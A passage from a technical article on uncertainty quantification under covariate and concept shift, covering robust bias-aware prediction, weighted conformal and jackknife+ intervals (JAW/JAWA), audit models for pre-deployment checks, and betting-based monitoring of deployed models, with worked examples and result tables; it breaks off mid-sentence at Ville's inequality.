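Suppose each case in the two-group population has a yes-or-no label, and the correct label is "yes" for 95% of group A and 70% of group B. The source is 80% A, so 90% of its labels are "yes". The target is 30% A. The only feature is the overall share of "yes". The robust predictor must satisfy 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.9, where a and b are its probabilities of "yes" in groups A and B, and the solution is a = 97.6% and b = 59.8%. Importance weighting with the same feature gives 77.5% for every case, and ignoring the shift gives 90%.

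Other label distributions would also produce 90% "yes" in the source. The next table gives the expected loss on the target, in bits, for three of them.

| True share of "yes" in A and B | Ignoring the shift | Importance weighting | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100% and 50% | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 87.5% and 100% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The robust predictor has the same loss in every row. That loss is the lowest in the first two rows, but importance weighting has a far lower loss in the third, where B is easy to predict. More features could reduce the robust predictor's loss. With the share of "yes" in each group as a separate feature, G contains only the true distribution, and the loss in the first row falls to 0.70, the lowest possible.

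### Why the entropy bounds the loss

The robust column is constant because of a short argument. From the formula for h, the loss at one example is

−log h(y | x) = log Z(x) − θ·f(x, y)/w(x)

where Z(x) is the normalising sum. Now average over the target. Since q(x)/w(x) = p(x), the last term becomes the source average of θ·f, which is θ·c for every label distribution in G. The expected loss is therefore the same for all of them. One of them is h itself, and its expected loss is its own entropy. So if the true label distribution is in G, the expected loss equals the entropy of the predictions, which here is 0.73 bits.

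In practice c comes from a finite sample, so Liu and Ziebart allow some slack in the constraints, which has the same effect as a penalty on large θ. The equality then becomes an upper bound. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) gives an example in which the entropy on the target was 0.93 and the loss was 0.74. Using features up to third order lowered the entropy to 0.73 and the loss to 0.53.

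An auditor could calculate this bound from unlabelled target inputs. A second bound follows from the game, in which uniform guessing is one of the available predictors. The robust predictor's worst-case loss therefore can't be higher than that of uniform guessing.

Both bounds concern average loss, and neither implies calibration. In the two-group example, the predictor is overconfident in A (it predicts 97.6% when the true probability is 95%) and underconfident in B (59.8% when the true probability is 70%). Someone who relied on its individual probabilities in A would take more risk than they thought, even though the average bound holds exactly.

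### When the true labels fall outside the set

Sampling error is the mildest violation of the premise. With 100 source labels, the measured share of "yes" has a standard error of three percentage points, so the true distribution almost never matches the measured average exactly. The slack allows for this mismatch, and standard bounds on sampling error give the amount needed. Importance weighting has no comparable rule for its penalty, because the right penalty depends on how well the source sample represents the target.

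Concept shift is a more serious problem. If the share of "yes" in B falls from 70% to 50% after the source data were collected, the expected loss rises to 0.81 bits, but the stated bound stays at 0.73.

A wrong density ratio can make the loss exceed the bound even if the true distribution is in G, because q(x)/w(x) no longer equals p(x). If the estimated ratios describe a target with 40% of cases in A instead of 30%, the predictions become 96.6% and 63.6%, and their entropy on the real target is 0.726 bits. If the true shares are 100% and 50%, which the source data allow, the loss is 0.754 bits, which is higher than that entropy.

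### Results on small datasets

Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they drew biased source samples and unbiased target samples 50 times. The averages appear in the published reply to the reviewers of *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart later used tasks with more classes, and handwritten digits with noise added to the target images. The table gives the average loss in bits on the target and leaves out the later paper's kernel methods.

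| Dataset | Uniform guess | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 8.15 | 4.94 | 1.94 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 4.37 | 4.01 | 2.55 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 8.73 | 2.09 | 1.59 |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

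A reviewer objected that the robust predictor was mostly "only marginally better" than uniform guessing. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating a uniform guess was hard on these tasks, and that real systems need predictors that can indicate when they are uncertain. Both points seem fair. The predictions on Mushroom are nearly uninformative, but that is still much better than being confidently wrong. On Nursery, where the source patterns also held in the target, the robust method's caution made it 0.21 bits worse.

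The robust predictor mainly improves confidence estimates rather than accuracy. On a satellite-image dataset, logistic regression and the robust predictor were both right in 10% of cases, but logistic regression had a loss of 13.27 bits and the robust predictor 2.57. This difference helps in deciding when to abstain or which examples to have labelled, but it is of little use to someone who needs an answer to every case.

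Kernel methods, which supply a very large set of features with modest computation, lowered the robust method's loss on the digits from 0.48 to 0.39 bits. On Vehicle they lowered it only from 1.94 to 1.92, while the loss of importance weighting rose from 4.94 to 87.69. Adding features constrains the opponent more tightly in the robust method but gives importance weighting more freedom to extrapolate. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart also prove that with a sufficiently rich kernel, an accurate ratio and overlapping distributions, the robust loss converges to the best achievable loss as the amount of data grows.

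### Predicting numbers

Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, extended the approach to regression. A uniform guess isn't available when the label can be any real number, so the method needs a base distribution h₀(y | x), which the user chooses in advance. As *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes, the loss is then relative, the predictor's logarithmic loss minus the base's. The solution has the same form as before, multiplied by the base:

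h(y | x) ∝ h₀(y | x) · exp(θ·f(x, y)/w(x))

With a Gaussian base and features that are quadratic in y, the prediction is also Gaussian. It is easiest to describe by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let the base have mean μ₀ and precision τ₀, and let the fitted features contribute a mean m(x) and a precision τ. Then

precision = τ₀ + τ/w(x)

mean = (τ₀μ₀ + (τ/w(x)) · m(x)) / precision.

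Suppose the base has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the features contribute a mean of 20 with standard deviation 1. At a source-to-target ratio of 1, the prediction is 19.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. At a ratio of 0.01, the two precisions are equal, so the prediction is 10 with a standard deviation of 7.1. At a ratio of 0, the prediction is the same as the base, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

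The density ratio thus controls how quickly the prediction returns to the base, as the kernel does in a Gaussian process. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes that the base matters most when the shift is large. If the base in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, no prediction's standard deviation could exceed 2, however far the input lay from the source. If the true distribution is in the constraint set, the method therefore guarantees only that the expected loss is no worse than the base's. Later work combines the Gaussian form with deep networks and uses it to control a drone.

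### Poor density estimates and many inputs

Importance weighting and the robust predictor both need the density ratio, but importance weighting uses it only in training, where an error distorts the fitted model. The robust predictor also uses the ratio at every new input to scale the margin, so an error there directly changes the predicted probability. If the true source-to-target ratio is 0.1 but the estimate is 1, a margin of 3 gives a probability of 95% instead of 57%.

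The predictor depends most on the density ratio estimates in the tails, where they are least reliable because there are few examples. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) identifies the tails as crucial for controlling error under covariate shift. Liu and Ziebart limited the ratio in their experiments. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart estimated it with a classifier and left the problem of inaccurate ratios in high dimensions to future work.

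Even a perfect ratio can make predictions uninformative when there are many inputs. If the inputs are independent and each contributes a factor of 0.8 to the source-to-target ratio, ten of them give a ratio of 0.11 and fifty give 0.000014. With fifty inputs, a margin of 3 becomes a probability of 0.50001, even though none of the shifts is large and some may be unrelated to the label. A classifier could also use a hospital's watermark on its scans to separate the two populations perfectly, which would make the estimated ratio close to zero everywhere.

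Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, acknowledge that the original predictor can be too conservative. To address this, they introduce a "generalization distribution", which covers the region where the user is willing to assume that source averages hold. This distribution replaces p in the ratio, and importance weights transfer the source averages to it. Setting it equal to the source gives the original robust predictor, while setting it equal to the target gives importance weighting, a special case already proved in the 2014 paper. In a two-dimensional example with 100 points, the loss fell as the region grew but rose again when it reached the full target.

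The user can also choose different regions for different groups of features. If a feature depends on only three of the fifty inputs, its scaling factor can be 0.8³ = 0.51 instead of 0.8⁵⁰ = 0.000014. This requires the source average, reweighted for the other 47 inputs, to hold in the target. The reweighting brings back some of the variance that the robust method avoided. The right region depends on how the labels behave outside the source, so the user cannot identify it from the source labels alone.

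### Guarding against a bounded concept shift

The robust predictor still assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2025) drops this assumption but limits how much the relation can change. Its conformal method corrects for covariate shift with the usual density-ratio weights. A change in the relation itself, called concept shift, can't be detected from unlabelled inputs, so the method is calibrated for the worst such change within that limit.

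The size is a divergence between the source and target label distributions, which must be at most ρ at essentially every input. Ai and Ren allow a family of divergences and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in their experiments. Suppose an interval would cover a share β of the labels under covariate shift alone. The worst coverage after a concept shift of size ρ is the smallest z for which

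z · ln(z/β) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The method finds the β for which this worst case equals 1 − α and uses that β as the target level in weighted conformal prediction. With ρ = 0.01, a 90% target becomes 93.7% and an 80% target becomes 85.2%. In the earlier example with nine weighted errors and a total weight of 11, the errors' combined weight must now reach 0.852 × 11 = 9.4 instead of 8.8. It is only 9, so the half-width goes from 9 to infinity.

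Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary weighted conformal prediction, and the source must still cover the target. Errors in an estimated ratio also matter slightly more than they do with ordinary weighting. At ρ = 0.01 and a 90% target, the bound on lost coverage is about 1.25 times as large. For inputs with many dimensions, Ai and Ren add a second version that also estimates the distribution of the model's errors at each input. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow, so one good estimate can make up for a poor one.

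In a simulation with 50 inputs and a true ρ of 0.01, ordinary and weighted conformal intervals fell short of 90% coverage, while the new intervals came very close to it when given the true ρ. An older method by Cauchois and colleagues, which guards against the worst joint shift of inputs and labels, exceeded the target and often returned infinite intervals. But the simulated shift was nearly the worst possible for a 90% interval. It raised the share of errors above 1.86 from 6.3% to 10%, which is what the formula allows at ρ = 0.01. With a less harmful shift of the same size, the new intervals' coverage would be above the target.

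Tests on real data gave the same ranking. In one, a model trained on New York census records predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary intervals covered less than that, weighted intervals came closer, and the new method achieved approximately the right coverage over a range of ρ.

That range went up to 0.04, which is a small shift. For Gaussian noise, moving the mean by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, so 0.04 allows a move of 0.28 standard deviations. A move of one standard deviation needs ρ = 0.5, which raises a 90% target to about 99.97%. At that level, a finite interval needs about 3,800 calibration examples even without covariate shift. If the analyst knew that the mean had moved by one standard deviation and nothing else had changed, a level of about 98% would be enough. The worst-case level is higher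 because the analyst doesn't know what kind of change occurred.

Choosing ρ is the weak point. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample of the target, or reporting intervals for several values of ρ. Without target labels, reporting several intervals is a sensitivity analysis, and the user has to decide which value is believable.

### A prior that depends on the new input

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over a model's parameters and update it with the labelled data. In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, a new input x* has no effect on this distribution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, NeurIPS 2025) introduces a method called VIDS (variational inference under distribution shift), which makes the prior depend on x*.

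For a yes-or-no label, the prior density of the parameters θ is proportional to

Π p(yes | x, θ) · p(no | x, θ), with the product over the training inputs and x*.

This is the likelihood of having seen one "yes" and one "no" at each of these inputs. Each factor is largest when the two labels are equally likely, so the prior favours parameters that make uncertain predictions at x*. Near the training data, the real labels can outweigh the prior. The earlier paper *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) also uses unlabelled test inputs, but it favours parameters that make confident predictions there because it assumes that the labels are unambiguous.

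The exact calculation is intractable, so a second network takes a summary of the training inputs together with x* and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the model's last layer. VIDS then averages the model's predictions over weights sampled from this distribution. To train the second network without target data, VIDS draws many small random subsets of the training set. These often differ from the full set by chance, so they serve as simulated covariate shifts, and a penalty discourages uneven performance across them.

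The argument for VIDS over distance-based methods also applies to the robust predictor. Suppose the training inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the target inputs cover the whole range. Predictions far from the boundary are easy despite the lack of training data there. The robust predictor's density ratio would still push those predictions towards 50%, while a method that learns which shifts harm performance might not.

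Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough small samples, at least one will resemble the target, provided the source covers it. The theorem doesn't explain their experimental results, because the number of samples required can be very large. In the two-group population, it takes about 200,000 samples of 20 cases to have a 95% chance that one comes within five percentage points of the 30/70 mix. The experiments drew 10 to 30 samples per training step for at most 150 steps. Several experiments also reversed a 90/10 mix to 10/90, which a sample of 20 would practically never reproduce.

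The prior may explain less than it seems to. The experiments multiply its term in the training objective by 0.01 or less. In regression, where the noise is modelled as Gaussian with fixed variance, the part of the prior that depends on x* pulls the prediction towards the middle of the label range, but this alone does not widen the interval.

On simulated data with yes-or-no labels and the middle of the input range missing, VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best of three other distance-aware methods, at the same accuracy of 90%. It was more accurate than all three in six image experiments with corrupted pictures and faces with changed attributes. On three regression datasets, its errors were the lowest or close to it. The real-data results cover only accuracy and prediction error, so the evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes from the simulations.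 VIDS was not compared with ensembles or robust bias-aware prediction. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) has since used the adaptive prior to outline structures in ultrasound images of children's hearts.

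## Auditing a model before it is deployed

An audit is a check on a finished model before anyone relies on it. The auditor may be the developer, a customer or a regulator, and in *JAWS* Prinster, Liu and Saria describe a regulator who has few resources and no detailed knowledge of how the model works inside. An auditor can ask three questions:

- Is the model calibrated on the target?
- What interval contains the true value at a set rate, such as 90%?
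- How likely is this particular prediction to be wrong by more than a given tolerance?

The auditor usually has labelled source data but only unlabelled inputs from the target. The audit's results then depend on the density ratio and on the assumption of covariate shift. A small set of target labels removes the need for both.

### Is the model calibrated on the target?

In the two-group example, weighting the source results by the density ratio recovers the model's 77.5% accuracy on the target, although its stated confidence is 90%. With 100 source labels, this estimate depends mostly on the 20 from group B. One more error in group B would lower it by 3.5 points, compared with less than 0.4 for one in group A. The estimate's standard error is about seven points, compared with four for 100 labels from the target itself. If the model's confidence varies, the auditor can estimate the ECE on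 the target by computing the weighted accuracy and confidence in each confidence bin, then averaging the gaps between them in proportion to the bins' total weights.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, use the same weights to adapt existing calibration methods to the target without target labels. For temperature scaling, this means choosing the temperature that minimises the weighted loss on source data. With two classes, the example's temperature is 1.78, which lowers every confidence from 90% to 77.5%. The model is then calibrated on the target as a whole, but its confidence is 17.5 points too low in A and 7.5 points too high in B. Pampari and Ermon also found that models trained with domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs to improve accuracy on the target, were still poorly calibrated there.

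Weighting requires the source and target distributions to overlap. Park and colleagues tried to increase this overlap in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). They trained a feature map, a function that turns each input into a shorter description, so that a classifier had trouble telling source descriptions from target ones. They then estimated the density ratio on the descriptions, where it is less extreme, and used it as weights to calibrate the model. The method outperformed earlier ones in their experiments, which covered only classification.

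The map can discard information needed to estimate accuracy on the target. Suppose it removes all trace of the group in the two-group example. The source and target descriptions then have the same distribution, every weight is 1, and the estimated accuracy goes back to 90%. Labels still depend on inputs in the same way in source and target, but their relation to the descriptions now differs between the two. The map has therefore turned a covariate shift into a concept shift, which an auditor cannot detect from unlabelled data.

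### Intervals that use every label twice

Split conformal prediction sets some labels aside for calibration, so the model learns from fewer. Jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues introduced in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), uses every label for both purposes:

1. For each of the n labelled examples, fit the model on the other n − 1. Call the result μ₋ᵢ.
2. Record its error on the example it did not see, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|.
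3. For a new input x, compute the n lower ends μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and the n upper ends μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.
4. Take the k-th smallest upper end and the k-th largest lower end, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, as in split conformal prediction.

The older jackknife centres every interval on the full model's prediction. That model was trained on example i but not on the new example, so its errors on the two are not comparable. The leave-one-out model for example i was trained on neither. According to *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020), this symmetry makes a guarantee possible without further assumptions about the data or the model.

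*JAWS* adapts jackknife+ to covariate shift with JAW (jackknife+ weighted). JAW gives both endpoints from example i the weight that weighted conformal prediction would give that example, and places the new input's weight at ±∞. Suppose nine examples have leave-one-out errors of 1 to 9, in order, and α = 0.2. The model fitted without the last example predicts 47 for the new input, and the other eight predict 50. Jackknife+ gives an interval from 42 to 57. If the first six examples each have a weight of 0.5, and the other three and the new input each have a weight of 2, the total weight is 11. The endpoints on each side must then accumulate a weight of 8.8, which is 80% of the total, so the interval widens to 38 to 58.

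### Why the guarantee is 1 − 2α

Jackknife+ and JAW guarantee coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so an interval with a 90% target (α = 0.1) is guaranteed only 80% coverage. An auditor who needs a guaranteed 90% has to set α = 0.05, which gives wider intervals.

The factor of two comes from a counting argument that treats the new example's label as known. For each pair of examples, we fit a model on all the others and compare the pair's errors. When the pair is example i and the new one, this model is μ₋ᵢ. If the interval misses the new label, the new example must have had the larger error in its comparisons with examples that together hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. We call any example that meets this condition strange.

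With ten equally weighted examples and α = 0.2, a strange example wins at least eight of its nine matches, so it loses at most one. Three examples can all be strange if they beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. There can't be a fourth, because the six matches among four examples produce six losses, and four strange examples are allowed only four in total. Since the new example is equally likely to be any of the ten, the interval misses with a probability of at most 30%, compared with a target of 20%. For any number of examples, the probability of a miss is at most 2α.

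Circles can occur because each match uses a different model. In split conformal prediction, one model scores every example, so the errors form a single ranking and only two of the ten can be strange. For JAW, the same argument shows that strange examples have at most 2α of the total weight. Each example's share of the weight is the probability that it is the new one. As with weighted conformal prediction, this result requires exact density ratios and a source distribution that covers the target.

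*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that the factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions. In practice, though, Barber and colleagues generally found coverage very close to 1 − α. Jackknife+ often performed almost the same as the older jackknife, which lost coverage in some cases where removing one example changed the model a lot. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves that the two methods become equivalent in large samples when the learning algorithm is stable.

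The guarantee also holds only on average over possible training sets. *PRESCCO* (2026), which compares interval methods for medical data, notes that without further assumptions, the coverage of jackknife+ for the particular training set used can be arbitrarily low. Assuming stability restores a guarantee here too.

### Avoiding n rounds of training

JAW trains one model per labelled example. JAWA (JAW approximation) trains only the full model and estimates how removing each example in turn would change its parameters. It uses influence functions, which are derivatives of the fitted parameters with respect to an example's weight in the training data. A K-th order approximation adds the first K terms of a Taylor series to the full model's parameters.

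The simplest case is a model that predicts the average of its training labels. Suppose ten labels average 50 and one of them is 95. Without that label, the average is 45. The first-order approximation of this new average is 45.5, the second-order is 45.05 and the third-order is 45.005.

For a neural network on a personal computer, JAW took between 59 and 87 minutes on the five datasets in *JAWS*. First-order JAWA took at most 8 seconds and third-order JAWA at most 23. However, JAWA's 1 − 2α guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples or high order, and only if the training loss is smooth and curves upwards around the fitted parameters. Random forests lack the derivatives that JAWA requires. The experiments also used 200 labelled examples for training and another 200 to choose how strongly to penalise large parameters.

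Neither JAW nor JAWA suits an auditor who receives only predictions. JAW requires permission to rerun the training procedure, though the auditor need not understand it, and JAWA requires the derivatives of the training loss. Weighted split conformal prediction needs only the model's outputs on labelled examples that were not used to train it.

### How likely is a large error?

An interval with a fixed coverage rate can be unsuitable for a decision with a fixed error tolerance. In cancer treatment, clinicians commonly count a dose of radiation or chemotherapy as an error if it differs from the best dose by more than 5% or 10%. If a model predicts 50 units and the tolerance is 10%, the prediction is acceptable only if the best dose lies between 45 and 55. A clinician cannot tell how likely that is from a 95% interval of 44 to 56.

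Error assessment reverses the calculation by starting from the tolerated range and finding the smallest α whose interval fits inside it. It then reports 1 − α as the estimated probability that the prediction is within tolerance. For JAW, *JAWS* gives 1 − 2α as the guaranteed minimum for this probability.

Suppose there are 99 past patients, and the leave-one-out intervals of 94 of them lie inside the range from 45 to 55. The other five extend past both ends. If every patient has a weight of 1, the new patient brings the total to 100, and 94 of that lies within the range. So α is 0.06, the estimate is 94% and the stated minimum is 88%. Now suppose that patients like those five are three times as common in the target as in the source, that the new patient is one of them, and that patients like the other 94 are 0.9 times as common. The weight within the range is then 84.6 out of 102.6, which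 lowers the estimate to 82% and the minimum to 65%.

The proof in *JAWS* does not fully support the stated minimum, because it relies on a coverage guarantee that applies only when α is chosen in advance, and here α depends on the data. Suppose there is no shift, an auditor uses split conformal prediction with 99 calibration errors, and the model is within tolerance exactly 90% of the time. The reported probability averages 89.1% over calibration sets, which is below the true value, but in about one set in three it exceeds 90%. It is safer to treat the result as an estimate than as a lower bound for the patient in question.

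### The JAWS experiments

Prinster and colleagues used five public datasets from the University of California, Irvine, with between 5 and 99 features each: aircraft-wing noise, wine quality, wave energy, superconductors and crime rates. In each run they drew 200 training examples and sampled a shifted test set from the rest by exponential tilting. This method selects inputs with probability proportional to exp(β·x), so the density ratio is known exactly. They chose β so that the 200 examples had an effective sample size of about 50.

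JAW's average coverage over 1,000 runs per dataset exceeded the 90% target on all five datasets, with both neural networks and random forests. Weighted split conformal prediction also exceeded the target, with intervals of similar width. A more cautious jackknife that uses the most extreme leave-one-out predictions met the target too, but its intervals were generally wider.

JAW's advantage over weighted split conformal prediction was that its coverage varied less across runs. The table gives the standard deviation of coverage in percentage points, calculated from the published variances.

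| Dataset | Neural network, weighted split | Neural network, JAW | Random forest, weighted split | Random forest, JAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Wine | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Wave energy | 5.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Superconductors | 6.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Crime | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The gain ranges from large to negligible. It comes from not having to split 200 labels in half, so it would probably shrink with more data.

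Unweighted jackknife+ lost coverage in most conditions, but on the wave-energy data it kept its coverage at every strength of shift. Prinster and colleagues suspect that it loses coverage only when the shift makes hard cases more common. The two-group example is consistent with this, since a change in the mix would not affect a model that was equally accurate in A and B. Density ratios estimated by a classifier gave almost the same coverage as exact ones, though the true ratio again had the form that logistic regression assumes.

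In a separate test with 200 runs, JAWA was the only approximate method that consistently reached or nearly reached the target on the wing, wine and crime data. All the methods did well on the wave-energy data.

JAW's results for error assessment were less favourable. Prinster and colleagues measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 50 runs, JAW was better than both split methods for most datasets and tolerances, but only about as good as unweighted jackknife+.

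They attribute this to the smaller effective sample size, which may cancel the benefit of correcting for the shift. As evidence, they built the jackknife+ intervals from only 50 examples, and the AUROC of jackknife+ fell. The use of AUROC may also be part of the reason, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The weights of the labelled examples keep the same proportions to one another for every new input, so weighting mostly raises or lowers all the estimated probabilities together, which affects calibration but not ranking.

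Split conformal prediction is also an easier baseline to beat than it sounds. With a fixed tolerance, the unweighted version gives every input the same probability of error, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The weighted version's estimate varies between inputs only through the new input's density ratio. JAW and jackknife+ can also use the disagreement among their leave-one-out models, which probably explains their ranking ability.

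### A second model that predicts the first one's failures

All these methods rely on source labels, so none of them can detect a concept shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the auditor can get a few hundred or a few thousand labels from the target. Ordinary split conformal prediction with those labels already gives the right average coverage after any shift, as long as the target then stays the same. But it can still cover easy cases almost always and hard cases less than half the time.

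Zhou and colleagues' method leaves the original model unchanged and splits the target labels in half. On one half, the auditor records whether each of the original model's predictions was right, and trains an audit model to predict this from the input and signals such as the original model's confidence. The other half is for calibration. They use the audit model's output in two ways.

One way to use an audit model is to replace the original model's probabilities. If the original model predicts "tumour" with 99% confidence but the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the revised probabilities are 70% for "tumour" and 30% for "no tumour". With more than two classes, the remaining 30% has to be divided among the other labels, for example according to which labels were correct when the original model wrongly made the same prediction before. Split conformal prediction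 then turns the revised probabilities into sets of labels with at least 1 − α coverage on average, however poor the audit model is.

The other way is to keep the original probabilities but calibrate by group. With one threshold, such as an audit score of 0.7, the auditor calibrates separately on the cases above and below it. If there are several thresholds, the groups overlap, and the auditor uses a regression to find cut-offs that achieve the coverage target in every group.

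This second guarantee applies to groups defined by the audit model's scores, which may differ from the groups of cases that are truly hard. If the audit model puts a share d of all cases on the wrong side of a threshold, coverage in a true group that makes up a share g of the target can fall short by up to (1 + α)d/g. Suppose 10% of cases are truly hard and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases. A 90% guarantee then falls by 22 points to 68% for the hard group, and by 2.4 points for the rest.

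### When an audit model beats retraining

The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on the new labels. Zhou and colleagues give five examples where an audit model may do better:

- Labels become random in one region of the inputs and stay the same elsewhere.
- Labels were already random in that region, and the region becomes more common.
- Labels become gradually noisier along one feature.
- A fixed share of labels becomes wrong everywhere.
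- Nothing changes, so retraining can only add error.

In each of these cases, the original model's reliability is a simpler function than the label. For the region with random labels, the audit model needs to learn only one threshold on one feature, while a retrained model must relearn all the class boundaries and may fit the noise.

The simulation of the region with random labels used five classes and 100 features. The original model was trained on 10,000 examples, and 10% of the target cases lay in the region. The table shows averages over 50 runs with a 90% target. A case is hard if the original model is right at most half the time.

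| Target labels | Method | Coverage, hard cases | Coverage, easy cases | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Original model | 45% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 200 | Retrained model | 81% | 90% | 3.8 |
| 200 | Audit model, revised probabilities | 67% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 200 | Audit model, several groups | 74% | 96% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | Original model | 45% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Retrained model | 68% | 94% | 2.4 |
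| 1,000 | Audit model, revised probabilities | 84% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | Audit model, several groups | 90% | 92% | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | Original model | 46% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | Retrained model | 73% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | Audit model, revised probabilities | 87% | 91% | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | Audit model, several groups | 91% | 92% | 1.9 |

With 200 labelled examples, the retrained model covers more of the hard cases than the other models, but only because it lists nearly four of the five possible labels for every input, easy or hard. With 1,000 or more, the audit model is clearly better. Extra examples barely help the original model, because they make its threshold more precise but don't improve its ability to distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

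The benefit was smaller under covariate shift, when the region with random labels became more common. With 1,000 labels, coverage of hard cases was 74% for the original model, 76% for the retrained one and 81% to 82% for the two audit methods in the table. The original model's training data already included random labels in that region, so its probabilities were less confident there. With 5,000 labels, retraining reached 82%, about the same as calibration by group.

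In a version with only two classes, retraining appears to do better, covering 81% of hard cases compared with 62% for the best audit method. This would make sense, because with two classes, knowing whether a prediction is wrong also determines the label, so auditing is not obviously easier than predicting the label. But the published averages for the retrained model imply that over a third of the cases were hard, while those for the other methods imply a tenth or less, so the comparison may not be like for like.

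Two tests used real images. In one, a tumour classifier trained at one hospital was tested on a dataset with 10% of its images from another hospital. In the other, 10% of everyday photographs had heavily altered contrast. Zhou and colleagues could not know which cases were truly hard, so they estimated difficulty from the original model's accuracy on the 50 most similar held-out images. The audit methods again improved coverage of unreliable cases while keeping the sets small.

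An outside auditor might not do as well, because the audit model in these experiments also used distances in the original model's internal layers and comparisons with its training data. Zhou and colleagues say the original model's output probabilities are enough to build a useful audit model, but the main results do not show how well those probabilities work alone. They also propose that auditors who can retrain set aside some labels to compare the two approaches on cases with low audit scores, and use the audit model only if its coverage there is significantly higher.

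## Monitoring a model after it is deployed

An audit describes a model on one target distribution at one time. That distribution can change again a week later, so someone has to keep checking the model as new labels arrive. But a test designed to run once has a much higher error rate when run every day.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Suppose a hospital tests each day's predictions for a drop in accuracy, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. If accuracy stays the same and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

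Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve the problem, because every day gives the pooled average another chance to cross the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated yes-or-no data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). A standard lower bound on the average, with an error rate of 10%, worked as intended when they checked it once at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it as the data came in, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of runs. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value is generally not valid if the data influence when testing stops.

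One fix is to divide a total error allowance among all the tests, giving each a share inversely proportional to the square of its number. With a total of 1%, the test on day 365 would get an allowance of about one in 22 million. This correction reduces statistical power because it doesn't account for how much data the tests share.

### Betting against no change

A better solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. If she wins a lot of money, that is strong evidence of a change.

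She bets on conformal p-values, which turn each new error into a rank. For a new example with nonconformity score v and n earlier scores,

p = (number of scores above v + u · number of scores equal to v) / (n + 1)

where the equal scores include v itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. With calibration errors of 1 to 9, a new error of 8.5 has one error above it, so p = (1 + u)/10, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Unusually large errors give small p-values. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent of one another, provided each one ranks the new example against all the data before it.

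Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the betting function

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1.

Each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by h(p). Before seeing the next p-value, she chooses ε = −1 to bet on small values, ε = 1 to bet on large ones, or ε = 0 to not bet. If nothing has changed, h(p) averages 1 whatever she chooses, so her expected wealth after the next bet equals her current wealth. A non-negative process with this property is called a test martingale.

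Suppose a shift makes the errors so large that every p-value is 0.05. With ε = −1, each p-value multiplies her wealth by 1.45. Her wealth reaches 86 after twelve p-values and 125 after thirteen, so an alarm set at 100 goes off at the thirteenth.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits false alarms. If nothing has changed,

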